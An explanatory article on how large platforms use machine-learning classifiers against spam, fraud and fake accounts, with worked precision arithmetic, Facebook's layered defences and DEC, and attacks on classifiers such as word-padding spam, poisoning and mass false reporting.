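# Machine-learning defences against fraud and abuse on large platforms, and how they hold up under attack

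## How platforms use machine learning against fraud and abuse, and how it is attacked

Social networks, email services, marketplaces and banks use machine learning to find the small share of their traffic that comes from people trying to cheat the company or its users. They look for fake accounts, spam, payment fraud, abusive text, scam advertisements, and phishing pages, which imitate real sites to collect passwords. The main tool is a classifier, a model that scores how likely an account, message, payment or advertisement is to be abusive. Engineers train it on past cases labelled abusive or legitimate, and the platform acts on new cases that score high.

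Freeman (2018), then a research scientist at Facebook, said in his talk *You Can't Just Turn the Crank* that using machine learning against abuse is "anything but a textbook process", although he granted that there is plenty of data and a yes-or-no question to answer on every request. Much of the difficulty is that the people the classifier stops change what they do. A spammer whose posts no longer appear will try different posts that are not in last month's training data.

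### From an action to a response

*Osprey*, by Miller and Ayu, describes the rules engine that the chat platform Discord uses to check user actions, such as a day-old account posting a link. Each action arrives as a structured record that holds its type, the account's identifier, its email and network addresses, and whatever else the engineers chose to include. A platform uses such records to derive features, which are measured properties such as the account's age or its number of messages per hour. Discord's staff write rules over these features in a small language modelled on Python. A rule can also call a machine-learning model and use its score as one input among many. For example, one function in the published code returns a score between 0 and 1 from a link-spam model. When a rule's conditions hold, the engine can attach a label such as "spammer" to the account, which investigators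 see when they look it up, and can send a verdict such as "reject" to the service that was about to publish the post. In December 2025 Discord put about 400 million actions a day through 2,288 rules, and the average action triggered roughly 500 of them.

A check before publication has to be quick, and some models are too slow for that. Twitter's *Fighting spam with BotMaker* (2014) describes the company's compromise. A first stage ran before a tweet was published and could refuse it or demand a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people solve more easily than programs do. A second stage ran the slower models shortly afterwards, and periodic jobs looked at behaviour over long periods. Twitter reported that spam fell by 55% when it switched on the checks before publication. It did not explain how it measured spam, and a platform can only count the spam it can recognise.

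The platform must also set a threshold, the score above which it acts, and there may be several. The curriculum of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), a body for people who do this work, gives an example in which the system automatically removes anything scoring above 0.99 and sends anything between 0.8 and 0.99 to human reviewers. LinkedIn's *California Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2024 describes the same division, with automatic filtering at creation and human review where the company is less sure. A platform can also respond more gently by challenging a day-old account with a CAPTCHA, limiting how often it posts, or removing a link and leaving the account alone. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate layer behind Facebook's classifiers that picks the response, and one of its options is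 to wait and see. Setting the threshold is a commercial decision as well as a technical one, because every flag either takes up a reviewer's time or inconveniences a customer.

### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is a legitimate case that the platform treats as abuse, and a false negative is an abusive case that it lets through. Precision and recall describe how a classifier balances these errors. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive cases that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags. Readers easily confuse this rate with precision because both concern innocent users, but precision is measured against flagged cases and the false-positive rate against legitimate cases, which vastly outnumber flagged ones on a large platform.

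Suppose a platform handles 1 billion actions a day, of which 0.1% are abusive (the prevalence of abuse). Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive actions | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Legitimate actions | 999,000 | 998,001,000 | 999,000,000 |

The classifier errs on one legitimate action in a thousand, and yet more than half of its flags are wrong: precision is 900,000 divided by 1,899,000, or about 47%. In general, with prevalence q, recall r and false-positive rate f,

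precision = qr / (qr + (1 − q)f).

The engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, to raise precision to 90% at the same recall. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is useless here because a program that flags nothing would score 99.90%, slightly higher than the 99.89% of the classifier in the table.

The assumed prevalence is realistic. Researchers at Persona, a company that sells identity verification, put the rate of bad actors at between 0.01% and 1%, depending on the use (Yeh, Lee and Pan, *Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling*, October 2025). *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) studied more than 500,000 online applications for accounts at a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. It capped the false-positive rate at 5%, as banks usually do for fear of losing customers. At that rate, even a classifier that caught every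 fraudulent application would flag about five honest applicants for each dishonest one.

Operators rarely publish the figures needed for this calculation. The social network Bluesky uses the same engine as Discord, and ROOST maintains the open-source version. ROOST's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* reports more than 45 million events a day and more than 100,000 automated enforcement actions, or about one action per 450 events. It omits the number of wrong actions and the number of missed cases, so readers cannot calculate the precision of the rules or the prevalence of abuse on Bluesky.

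Whether 47% is tolerable depends on what the platform does after a flag. A CAPTCHA would delay a million people by a few seconds, while banning them would cause a scandal every day. Automation also repeats a single error very fast. TSPA recounts that in March 2021 a bug at Twitter suspended users for up to 12 hours for tweeting the word "Memphis".

### How abuse differs from ordinary prediction

Phishing pages keep changing, so engineers can't collect training examples just once, as they could for a model that recognises cats. Such change in the data is called drift. TSPA treats the resulting decline of a deployed model as certain and says companies must retrain regularly. Some drift is innocent. The bank in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* expected its honest customers to change their habits over the eight months of the study, while fraudsters learned to fool the model in use. *Performative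 Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) defines performative drift as change caused by a model's own predictions. Retraining on fresh data helps with both kinds but carries a risk that Freeman calls "forgetting the past". If the newest data contain no examples of an old trick, perhaps because the old classifier had made it pointless, the new classifier may let it through again.

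The contest between platforms and spammers can move quickly. Search Engine Journal quotes Bier, of X (formerly Twitter), describing a team that was waiting for the spammers' next move and needed 12 to 18 hours to respond to it. In the same thread, a user complained that X had marked his account as spam by mistake. He got it back about 12 hours after asking for a review.

Labels that researchers take as correct, called the ground truth, are scarce for abuse. Competent abusers imitate ordinary users, so even a careful person may not be able to tell a fake review from an enthusiastic real one. Random sampling is too expensive because, at a fraud rate of 0.1%, a reviewer reads about a thousand cases to find one fraud. User reports are free, but users often misunderstand the rules, and some report innocent people to harass them. The worst problem for measurement is that unnoticed abuse stays in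 the data labelled "legitimate". Calculating recall requires the number of abuse cases the platform missed, which it does not know.

People also disagree about what counts as abuse. One subscriber may find a newsletter useful while another, who lost interest years ago, considers it spam. With hate speech, this disagreement causes harm, because a post that discusses hate speech contains many of the same words. TSPA notes that the groups targeted by hate speech write about it more, so the classifier makes more errors on their posts.

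### Evasion, poisoning and copying

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview that draws on Bursztein's work at Google, groups attacks on classifiers by what the attacker does to the model. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters abusive content or behaviour until the classifier lets it through. In the academic literature, this is often a gradient-based attack, which uses how the model's output responds to small changes in the input to compute the smallest change that alters its decision. Practitioners mostly report cruder methods.

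Poisoning happens earlier, in the classifier's training data. An attacker can add false examples to shift the boundary between good and bad in their favour, as spammers have tried with Gmail by reporting their own mail as "not spam". Attackers can also use false reports against other users. In a case from TSPA's curriculum, Instagram users said they lost their accounts after mass false reports from scammers who wanted to sell their usernames. If reports lead directly to penalties, such an attack may not involve the training data. Bursztein advises platforms to check that reports are authentic and combine them with other signals before punishing anyone.

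Attackers often copy a classifier to prepare for another attack, a practice the literature usually calls model stealing. They send it a long series of inputs, record the outputs and train a substitute that behaves alike. They can then test evasions on the substitute without the defender seeing. A related privacy attack works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This matters more for medical models than for spam filters, but it is part of the standard vocabulary. According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive models.

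### What the attacker knows

A claim that a classifier is secure or has been broken means little without a threat model, a description of the assumed attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the four parts of a threat model that the field commonly uses. The goal is what the attacker wants, such as getting a link in front of a thousand readers. Knowledge covers the training data, the features and the learning algorithm, each of which the attacker may know fully, partly or not at all. Capabilities are what the attacker can do, such as send inputs, watch outputs or add examples to the training data. Strategy is the plan for using these to reach the goal. They ask researchers to apply all four parts to the whole system, because a spammer who knows everything about a model but nothing about the processing in front of it still knows little about the system. They also ask researchers to consider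 cost. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 27% did not mention economics at all, and only 20% experimented on real systems.

What an attacker knows about a defence depends heavily on feedback, meaning anything that shows whether an attempt was detected. Outsiders cannot read Google Translate's code, but anyone can enter a sentence and see the result at once, as often as they like. A spammer also controls the input to a platform's spam defence, but may see only a delayed effect, or none. Apruzzese and colleagues call such systems "invisible" because an outsider may not know whether anything happened, when, why, or what changed. A spammer whom Facebook blocks cannot tell which of several layers of defence was responsible, and the same post may get a different response on a second try.

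Most academic attacks assume conditions closer to those of the translation service, where attackers can make many queries and get prompt answers. To deny attackers these conditions, Bursztein recommends that platforms give little feedback, delay it, never return a confidence score, and limit how often one account or network address can try. He acknowledges that this limit gives attackers a reason to acquire more accounts and addresses, and a market has grown up to supply them.

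Secrecy has limits too. In 2014 Twitter said that spammers had almost all the information its anti-spam systems had, because the company offered the same data to outside developers. Silent blocks also leave honest users with as little information as spammers, which makes mistaken blocks harder to correct.

### When an attack pays

A technically possible attack may still never come. For someone who attacks for money, and at scale, the condition is

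p × v > c,

where v is the value of one success, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and c the cost of an attempt. Florêncio and Herley make the argument in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which starts from the puzzle that most internet users come to no harm in a given year although their defences are full of holes. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account. Finding out the dogs' names of a million people costs far more than the accounts are worth. A mass attack has to be profitable on average, and the odd spectacular success does not help.

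In an invented example, a spam post that reaches its readers earns 50 cents, and each attempt costs 2 cents once the spammer has paid for the account and the network address. With no defence, the spammer makes a profit of 48 cents a post. A classifier with 90% recall lets through one attempt in ten, so the average attempt brings in 5 cents and leaves a profit of 3 cents. At 96% recall the spammer breaks even, and at 99% they lose 1.5 cents per attempt. The platform could instead keep the classifier at 90% recall and use CAPTCHAs and rate limits to raise the cost of an attempt above 5 cents, which would also make spam unprofitable. A small gain in recall near the top of the scale can therefore matter more than a large one lower down, and a mediocre classifier can be good enough against an attacker with thin margins.

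A successful attack can also suddenly become worth more, even if the defence hasn't changed. Bursztein writes that when the price of bitcoin soared in late 2017, a surge of people tried to mine it on Google's cloud computers. Mining there loses money for anyone who pays the bill, so they used free trials, stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts.

The formula fits some attackers badly. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Facebook, lists political and personal gain alongside economic gain as motives for running abusive accounts. No platform can estimate v for an attacker who wants revenge, and such an attacker may be willing to operate at a loss.

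### Fixed tests and opponents who adapt

The usual way to test a classifier is to measure its precision and recall on labelled data held back from training. Those data record what attackers did against an earlier defence. For example, if nine in ten abusive posts in last month's data use one trick and the tenth uses another, a new classifier that catches every instance of the common trick and none of the rare one has a measured recall of 90%. Once the classifier is live, the common trick earns spammers nothing and the rare one works every time, so those who can afford the rare one switch to it. When all the spammers have switched or given up, recall is zero, even though the model hasn't changed.

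Perdomo and colleagues gave this a general form in *Performative Prediction* (2020), with fraud detection among their examples. A fixed test estimates a model's average error on a distribution of cases D. After deployment, the cases come from D(θ), a distribution that depends on the model's parameters θ. They call the average error on D(θ) performative risk. One response is to retrain on whatever arrives, deploy, and repeat. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* points out that this process can reach a stable model only under strict assumptions. A spammer who keeps inventing new tactics may not meet them.

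Measurements taken after deployment are distorted in a different way. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a classifier that at first catches 950 attacks at 95% precision, which implies 50 false positives. It works so well that fraudsters give up, but honest users behave as before, so the false positives stay at 50. Once fewer than 50 attacks remain, the measured precision drops below half. A manager who watched only precision would think the classifier was failing and withdraw it, even though it had deterred the attacks. On the platform in the table above, precision would likewise fall from 47% to about 8% if abuse fell to a tenth of its former level.

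Their remedy is to measure honest users and attackers separately. Honest users do not adapt to the classifier, so staff can use live traffic to measure how many of them it rejects. They sort live cases by score, label them from the top down until they have found as many wrongly rejected users as the company will accept, and set the threshold there. With a million cases, a limit of 0.1% and a fraud rate of 0.1%, they would stop after at most 2,000 labels. For attackers, the researchers keep a curated collection of known types of attack and measure the share that scores above the threshold, which is a little over 60% in their example. The method needs relatively few labels and gives more stable numbers, but the source is a vendor describing its own product, and the collection stays fixed until somebody adds new attacks to it.

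Testing on live traffic alone does not solve the problem either. Bursztein recommends that a company run a new classifier silently beside the old one and compare the two on the same traffic before the new one blocks anything. This will expose a model that someone has poisoned or that has got worse for other reasons. But spammers cannot react to a classifier that blocks nothing, so the comparison still uses traffic they have adapted to the old one.

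## Fake accounts on Facebook: detection in layers

Spammers on a social network need accounts to post from, and they replace the ones the platform closes. Stein, Chen and Mangla, who worked at Facebook, described how the company dealt with this in *Facebook Immune System* (2011). The system checked every read and write, including page loads as well as posts. In March 2011 it ran 25 billion checks a day, with a peak of 650,000 a second. When a user was waiting for the result, it had to answer in under 50 milliseconds.

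Attackers used fake accounts to get round the limits on what one account may do, to raise a page's ranking with mass likes, and to send spam and phishing messages under a false name. A hijacked account was worth more to them because its owner's friends already trusted it. Since a fake account earns money only while it exists, Stein and colleagues wanted to close each one early enough that attackers could no longer justify the expense of making more.

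### How attackers and defenders take turns

Stein and colleagues divide the contest into four phases. During Attack, the platform has not noticed the attack. During Detect, it knows about the attack but is still preparing a response, for example by training a model. Defense begins when the response works and lasts until the attacker notices. During Mutate, the attacker looks for a way around the response, and then the cycle starts again. The platform wants to shorten Attack and Detect and prolong Defense and Mutate.

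In one early phishing campaign, the phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts, and Facebook filtered the text. When the phishers scattered punctuation and images through the messages, Facebook turned to users' spam reports and the network addresses the messages came from. To keep going, the phishers had to route their traffic through proxies and botnets (networks of infected computers), which costs far more than rewording a message. Engineers usually pick features by how well they predict, but Stein and colleagues also considered how much it would cost an attacker to change each one.

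Facebook prolonged the Defense phase by concealing its response. It hid a suspected phisher's messages from their recipients but left them visible to the phisher.

Stein and colleagues put speed ahead of accuracy. They would rather have a false-positive rate of 2% today, on an attack that affects 1,000 users, than 1% tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000. In one phishing attack that they plot by the hour, the system detected nothing until the eighth hour, and by then the accounts of people who had given away their passwords were spreading the attack. The argument is convincing for attacks that spread from friend to friend. It is weaker for a fake account that stays dormant for months, because the platform has time to check carefully and a hasty decision can harm an innocent user.

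Challenges did not always stop attackers either. Koobface, malware that spread through Facebook, showed the site's CAPTCHAs to the owners of infected computers and falsely warned that their machines would shut down unless they solved them. Many people complied, and Koobface solved about as many CAPTCHAs as human users did.

### Four layers

A decade later, Apruzzese and colleagues described Facebook's spam defences as a funnel with four layers, all of which an attacker has to get through.

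The automation layer checks for actions by programs, whether or not the visitor is logged in. It also stops anyone from sending the system a rapid series of test inputs, which many academic attacks require. The access layer checks whether a user legitimately obtained the right to post, and this is where Facebook looks for fake and hijacked accounts. The activity layer examines behaviour, such as how fast an account acts, its mix of posts, likes and requests, and how it interacts with other users. Spammers have to behave differently from ordinary people to reach their goal, even if each of their posts looks normal. Only the application layer evaluates the content itself, such as nudity, hate speech or gun sales, which real users with real accounts also post. Researchers who attack "the spam classifier" usually have a model in this layer in mind.

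The layers share information. A fake-account detector in the access layer may score an account as suspicious, but not highly enough to block it. The activity layer can then use that score to give the account a lower rate limit. Suppose an ordinary new account may send 50 friend requests a day and a suspicious one only ten. A spammer with suspicious accounts now needs five times as many for the same reach, while an honest user whose account was wrongly flagged may never notice the limit.

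A blocked attacker cannot tell which layer was responsible, which makes it hard to learn by trial and error. For example, a spammer might use a script to post an image from a new account. If the account caused the block, changing the image will not help. If the account and the script would each have caused a block, fixing only one will also fail, and the spammer may wrongly conclude that the fix made no difference. Each layer can also combine fixed rules with several kinds of model. The case study contains no figures for how much abuse each layer stops. Freeman, who co-wrote it, worked for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

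### Deep Entity Classification

Xu and colleagues built Deep Entity Classification (DEC) to find abusive accounts that had escaped Facebook's other defences. An attacker can easily control how many friend requests his own account sends, but he can't control how many its friends send.

Xu and colleagues call a property of the account itself, such as its age, a direct feature. A deep feature is computed from the things linked to the account, for example the average age of its friends' accounts. "Deep" here means that the feature draws on the social graph, the network of links between users, groups, photos, devices and network addresses. It does not refer to deep learning. If a script registers hundreds of accounts from one network address, each may look normal on its own, but the features of that address and of the other accounts registered from it reveal that they are fake.

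When a user does something on Facebook, DEC may schedule a new check of the account. The longer the account has been active, the longer the system waits between checks. For each check, it collects data on linked users and objects, usually two steps out, which includes friends of friends. It uses at most 50 neighbours for any one feature and draws a new random sample each time. It summarises numbers by their averages, extremes and percentiles, and categories such as home country by how common the most frequent value is and how mixed the values are. This produces more than 20,000 features per account.

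DEC leaves out the account's direct features. In an experimental spam model, "has posted a link" became so dominant that the model classed almost everyone who posted links as abusive. A spammer who found this out could also have put the address in a picture instead. Leaving out stated age, gender and country also prevented the model from treating young users as more suspicious just because attackers tend to give their fake accounts a young age.

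A model with 20,000 features needs a lot of training data, and careful human labels are expensive because a reviewer has to look at hundreds of signals for each account. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the model in two stages. For the first, they gathered about 32 million accounts that user reports, simple rules or traces of known attacks had flagged as fake, hijacked, spamming or scamming. They used 260 million random accounts without such flags as legitimate examples. These labels were approximate, and reviewers who checked a sample found that between 90% and 95% were correct. A neural network learned to predict all four kinds of abuse at once, and its last hidden layer reduced the 20,000 features to 32 numbers.

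The second stage was trained on only those 32 numbers for each of 240,000 accounts that people had labelled, half of them abusive. With so few inputs, a small model was enough, so Xu and colleagues used seven shallow decision trees, whose combined output is the final score. The system learned which patterns among neighbours matter from the cheap labels, then used the more expensive human labels to learn how to separate abusive accounts from legitimate ones.

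### Precision and recall

Xu and colleagues ran the main test on 30,000 abusive and 30,000 legitimate accounts, all of which had passed Facebook's early checks. They compared DEC with a conventional model that used about 100 features of each account's own behaviour, and with a version of DEC that had only the first training stage. The AUC (area under the curve) in the table is the probability that a random abusive account scores higher than a random legitimate one.

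| Model | AUC | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional behavioural model | 0.81 | Never reached 95% precision |
| DEC, first stage only | 0.89 | 22% |
| DEC, both stages | 0.90 | 50% |

The second stage hardly changes the AUC but more than doubles recall. The AUC covers every possible threshold, including many where Facebook would ban far too many innocent people. The human labels helped at the strict thresholds Facebook has to use.

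Half the accounts in this test were abusive, compared with only a few per cent on Facebook. Xu and colleagues do not state whether they corrected the precision figures for this difference. If they did not, a recall of 50% at 95% precision implies a false-positive rate of about 2.6%. With abuse at 5% of accounts, the formula in the previous section then gives a precision of only 50%. The comparison between the models would still hold, but the 95% can't be taken as the share of bans that would be correct on the live site.

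Xu and colleagues measured that share separately. Reviewers checked random samples of the accounts that DEC had flagged in production, and the three-day average of precision never fell below 97% over a month. This is much better evidence because it comes from the real mix of accounts, though it depends on the reviewers' judgement.

In a further test on 16,000 accounts drawn from all of Facebook, including those that other systems had already caught, DEC reached a recall of 98.1% at 95% precision and 95.5% at 99% precision. Its recall was 50% when the test left out these easier cases, and that figure is a better guide to what DEC added to the other systems.

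### How Facebook arrived at 27%

Xu and colleagues estimate that DEC reduced the number of abusive accounts on Facebook by 27%. To get there, reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen users each day for a month and found on average that 3.8% were abusive. This is the prevalence with DEC running. The researchers then added the accounts that DEC had caught and other systems had not, which brought the total to 5.2%. The reduction is

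(5.2 − 3.8) / 5.2 ≈ 27%.

The daily sample of 20,000 is large enough to keep the margin of error to about 0.3 percentage points. The 5.2% is less reliable because it describes a Facebook without DEC, which nobody observed. Calculating it requires assuming that no other system would have caught the accounts DEC closed a little later, and that attackers would have created the same number of accounts either way. If attackers replaced each closed account with a new one, DEC closed several accounts where only one would otherwise have existed, and 27% is too high, but if DEC discouraged some attackers from trying at all, 27% is too low.

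An experiment would not easily settle this because, as Xu and colleagues point out, attackers have no reason to adapt to a defence that covers only a small group of users. The researchers sometimes use a holdout instead, leaving a random sample of flagged accounts alone until the expected abuse happens. This measures precision more reliably, but it exposes other users to the abuse, and Facebook does not use holdouts for every type.

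At the time of the paper, DEC had been running for more than two years and had led Facebook to disable hundreds of millions of accounts. It used 0.7% of the company's computing power. According to Xu and colleagues, the accounts it removed would have used more than that, and DEC cut the human review needed to detect abusive accounts by 15% to 20%.

### Whether attackers can manipulate the neighbours

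Xu and colleagues argue that deep features would take attackers too much effort to manipulate. Before DEC, Facebook had seen attackers adapt to new detection systems within hours, but it had no such reports afterwards. During the month of measurements, the prevalence of abusive accounts did not rise and DEC's share of removals did not shrink. These results are encouraging, but a month is short, and Facebook may not have noticed every successful evasion. The 3.8% of accounts that remained abusive had got past DEC and the other defences.

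An attacker could try to control a fake account's neighbours by creating them too. Xu and colleagues argue that a group of fake accounts linked only to each other looks suspicious because it is isolated. If the group has a reasonable number of links to real users, nearly all its features will include data from people the attacker doesn't control, because DEC uses data from accounts up to two links away. The attacker also doesn't know what a normal group of friends looks like in Facebook's data. These are sound reasons to expect the attack to be difficult, but Xu and colleagues did not test them by building such a group.

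Xu and colleagues also considered a "forced-embedding attack", in which a network of abusive accounts befriends an innocent user so that DEC classifies the user as abusive. Deep features are robust because an account's owner cannot easily change what its neighbours look like, but this would also make it hard for the victim to escape the classification. They consider the attack difficult because DEC ignores friend requests that the victim has not accepted, and one abusive friend is not enough to get an account flagged. Flagged users can complete a challenge or ask for a human review.

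Much of this protection exists because both sides must consent to a Facebook friendship. On Instagram, anyone can follow a public account without asking. According to Global Voices' *Similar type of bot attacks target Instagram profiles of Serbian student movement* (2025), bots flooded the accounts of Serbian student protesters and of independent media in North Macedonia with fake followers in November 2025, in an attempt to get Instagram to shut the accounts down automatically. The students reacted quickly and prevented the damage.

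Two months later, such attacks appear to have succeeded. SHARE Foundation's *Instagram sabotage* reports that Meta suspended more than 20 Serbian accounts between 16 and 18 January 2026 for alleged rule breaches. Their owners included media outlets, journalists and activists, and several of the accounts had gained many fake followers shortly before. ARTICLE 19's *Serbia* cites at least 12 coordinated bot attacks that the country's independent journalists' association recorded between 8 and 30 January. The broadcaster Nova's account grew from about 204,000 followers to more than 244,000 in a few hours, then lost nearly 30,000 within days, according to Sicpublish's *Fake Follower Attacks*, an overview that draws on reports by press-freedom groups.

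Meta restored the suspended accounts after complaints, but the attacks continued. SHARE Foundation's *Instagram sabotage the saga continues* reports that large numbers of new followers arrived again a week after the suspensions, and that Nova.rs found a third of its followers were in India. BTA's *Reports of threats and attacks against journalists in Serbia* describes two anonymous emails to local media. One threatened to have their accounts shut down if they wrote "negatively about the president", and the other claimed responsibility for the attacks.

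Nobody has established who was behind the attacks, or whether they bought the followers from a commercial service. The link between the followers and the suspensions rests mainly on timing. The news portal Zoomer also received fake followers but kept its account, and some of the other targets faced mass false reports as well. No source connects the suspensions with DEC, which Xu and colleagues describe only on Facebook, so the Serbian case does not refute their claim. It does suggest that a platform should check whether an enemy could easily spoil a feature, even when the account's owner would find it hard to improve.

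Mass false reporting, as in TSPA's Instagram case, is an older way to make a platform act against its own users. *The Insta-mafia*, Kayser-Bril's investigation for the research group AlgorithmWatch, followed a few dozen teenagers, mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, who used simple scripts to report Instagram users hundreds of times. One of them said that once Instagram had suspended an account, he posed as its owner, took it over and sold it for $20 to $50. A second group, in Pakistan, targeted Facebook users for their beliefs. Kayser-Bril counted about 400 targets in forty countries, including Ahmadi Muslims, atheists, feminists and journalists. Facebook replied that it had invested heavily in detecting coordinated reports. The investigation dates from around the start of 2021, so it does not show how easily such attacks work today.

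User reports are also one source of the approximate labels in DEC's first training stage, so false reports could affect the model. Their influence is limited because rules supply more than half of the labels for abusive accounts, known attacks supply about a tenth, and the second stage relies on human reviewers. No source links the mass reporting to DEC. By 2011, Facebook was weighting reports by the reporter's reputation and limiting how many one person could send.

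When these measures fail, the victim depends on an appeal. Every victim Kayser-Bril interviewed considered Facebook's appeals useless, and a publisher in Norway said she had only ever got her posts or account back through personal contacts at the company. In March 2026, Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, would for the first time examine how the company disables accounts.

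### What Meta's figures measure

Meta publishes the number of fake accounts it acts on and an estimate of how many remain. The table's figures for the first half of 2025 come from a Meta report under the EU's code on disinformation, and those for the second half come from the report that followed it, Meta (2026).

| Quarter of 2025 | Fake accounts acted on | Estimated share that is fake |
|---|---|---|
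| First | 1 billion | 3% of monthly active users |
| Second | 687 million | 4% of monthly active users |
| Third | 692 million | 4% of daily active people |
| Fourth | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily active people |

Meta removed about 3.5 billion fake accounts over the year. Removals jumped in the fourth quarter, but the estimated share of fake accounts rose at the same time, so the jump is not clear evidence of success. The number of removals depends on how many fake accounts attackers create as well as how many Meta catches, and Meta expects it to vary for this reason. Each removal counts equally, whether the account lasted three minutes or sent spam for a year.

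A better defence can even reduce the number of accounts removed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* mentions that the company blocks millions of attempts to create fake accounts every day, which it leaves out of its figures. Suppose attackers try to open 100 million accounts, the sign-up filter stops half, and the platform later removes 49 million of the rest, leaving 1 million. If the filter stops 90% and the later removal rate stays the same, the platform removes only 9.8 million accounts, leaving 200,000. Both removals and surviving fake accounts fall by 80%.

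Meta's *Scam Protection Center* adds that the company found 99.90% of the fake accounts it removed in the fourth quarter before anyone reported them. The calculation leaves out fake accounts that neither Meta nor its users noticed, so it doesn't measure recall. The figure could be just as high if the company missed half of all fake accounts.

Prevalence is the more useful number because it estimates what remains. However, its base changed from monthly users to daily people in mid-2025, so the figures cannot be compared across the whole year. The 5% also cannot be compared with the 3.8% from the DEC study, which counted hijacked accounts as well. Prevalence is not a direct measure of harm, because Meta's definition of a fake account includes personal profiles made for pets or businesses. The estimate can also change when the labelling changes. In its March 2026 update, Meta attributed an apparent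 rise in nudity on Instagram to better training for the reviewers who label the samples, and said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence.

None of these figures shows how many real people lose their accounts by mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision across all enforcement of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was wrong. The March update gave a more favourable measure, reporting that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced in a quarter. The two figures are compatible because the first divides errors by Meta's actions and the second divides them by everything users posted. Neither gives an error rate for the 1.1 billion accounts.

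## Gmail's spam filter: disguised text and corrupted training data

Facebook's DEC relies on features that an account's owner can't easily change, but spammers write every word of the messages that an email filter is meant to catch. Early filters learned that some words, such as the names of certain drugs, occur mostly in spam. Spammers responded by breaking up those words with punctuation and padding their messages with words from ordinary correspondence.

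Much of the research on attacks against classifiers grew out of this contest. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues proposed a systematic approach to opponents who adapt, and tested it on spam. They knew of no earlier one. They noted that existing methods for handling drift allowed the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier. *Performative Prediction* (2020) took up the same point in a more general form. A 2018 paper, also titled *Adversarial classification*, calls the 2004 work pioneering.

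### Adding innocent words

A simple filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total reaches a threshold. In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time, the weight of a word w is

weight(w) = log₂ (share of spam containing w / share of legitimate mail containing w).

"Naive" refers to the assumption that words occur independently of one another, which lets the filter add the weights. In the invented example below, half of all mail is spam and the threshold is 4, so the filter blocks a message if it is at least 16 times as likely to be spam as legitimate.

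| Word | How common it is | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| pills | 16 times as common in spam | +4 |
| discount | 4 times as common in spam | +2 |
| click | Twice as common in spam | +1 |
| meeting | 4 times as common in legitimate mail | −2 |
| attached | Twice as common in legitimate mail | −1 |
| Tuesday | Twice as common in legitimate mail | −1 |

A message with the first three words scores 7, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds the other three, the score falls to 3 and the message gets through with the advertisement unchanged. The recipient may not see the added words. Bursztein describes a spammer who hid the names of many reputable websites in a part of the message that Gmail did not display.

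### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues treat the filter and the spammer as two players in a game. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with every word he changes. He looks for the changes that will get the message past the filter with the smallest loss, and he doesn't bother if that loss would exceed the message's value to him. The filter's owner loses a little when spam gets through and much more when the filter blocks a legitimate message.

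In the main experiment, the spammer gained 20 units from a successful message and lost one for each word he added, so he could add up to 20 words without a net loss. The data were 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages when the spammer left them unchanged, and all 481 when he added words. Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that accounts for the spammer's likely changes, and it missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

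For each incoming message, the new filter identifies which spam messages the spammer would have turned into exactly this one and adds their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam. In the example above, a spammer with the 7-point advertisement would send a message that scores 3 and contains "meeting", "attached" and "Tuesday", so the filter rates such a message as more likely to be spam than its score alone would suggest.

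The new filter also blocked no legitimate messages in the added-words test, whereas the ordinary one blocked two. This result depends on the questionable assumption that every spammer who can disguise a message does so, which means that a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate. Applied strictly, this assumption would let through spam whose sender could have added the words but didn't.

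The model also assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows every weight in the filter. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called such perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how much an attacker could learn by sending test messages.

When Dalvi and colleagues simulated several rounds between the spammer and the filter, the contest never reached a stable state. The words that the spammer added became common in spam, so the next filter gave them positive weights and the spammer stopped using them. Once the words appeared only in legitimate mail, the following filter gave them negative weights again, and the spammer went back to using them. This simple simulation reproduced the "forgetting the past" that Freeman warned about.

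### What a spammer can find out

The same year, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words a spammer who does not know the weights needs to add. They trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but maximum entropy training sets the weights directly to separate spam from legitimate mail. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

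| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Much more common in ordinary text than in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| The first helpful words that testing turns up | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The most helpful words that testing turns up | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

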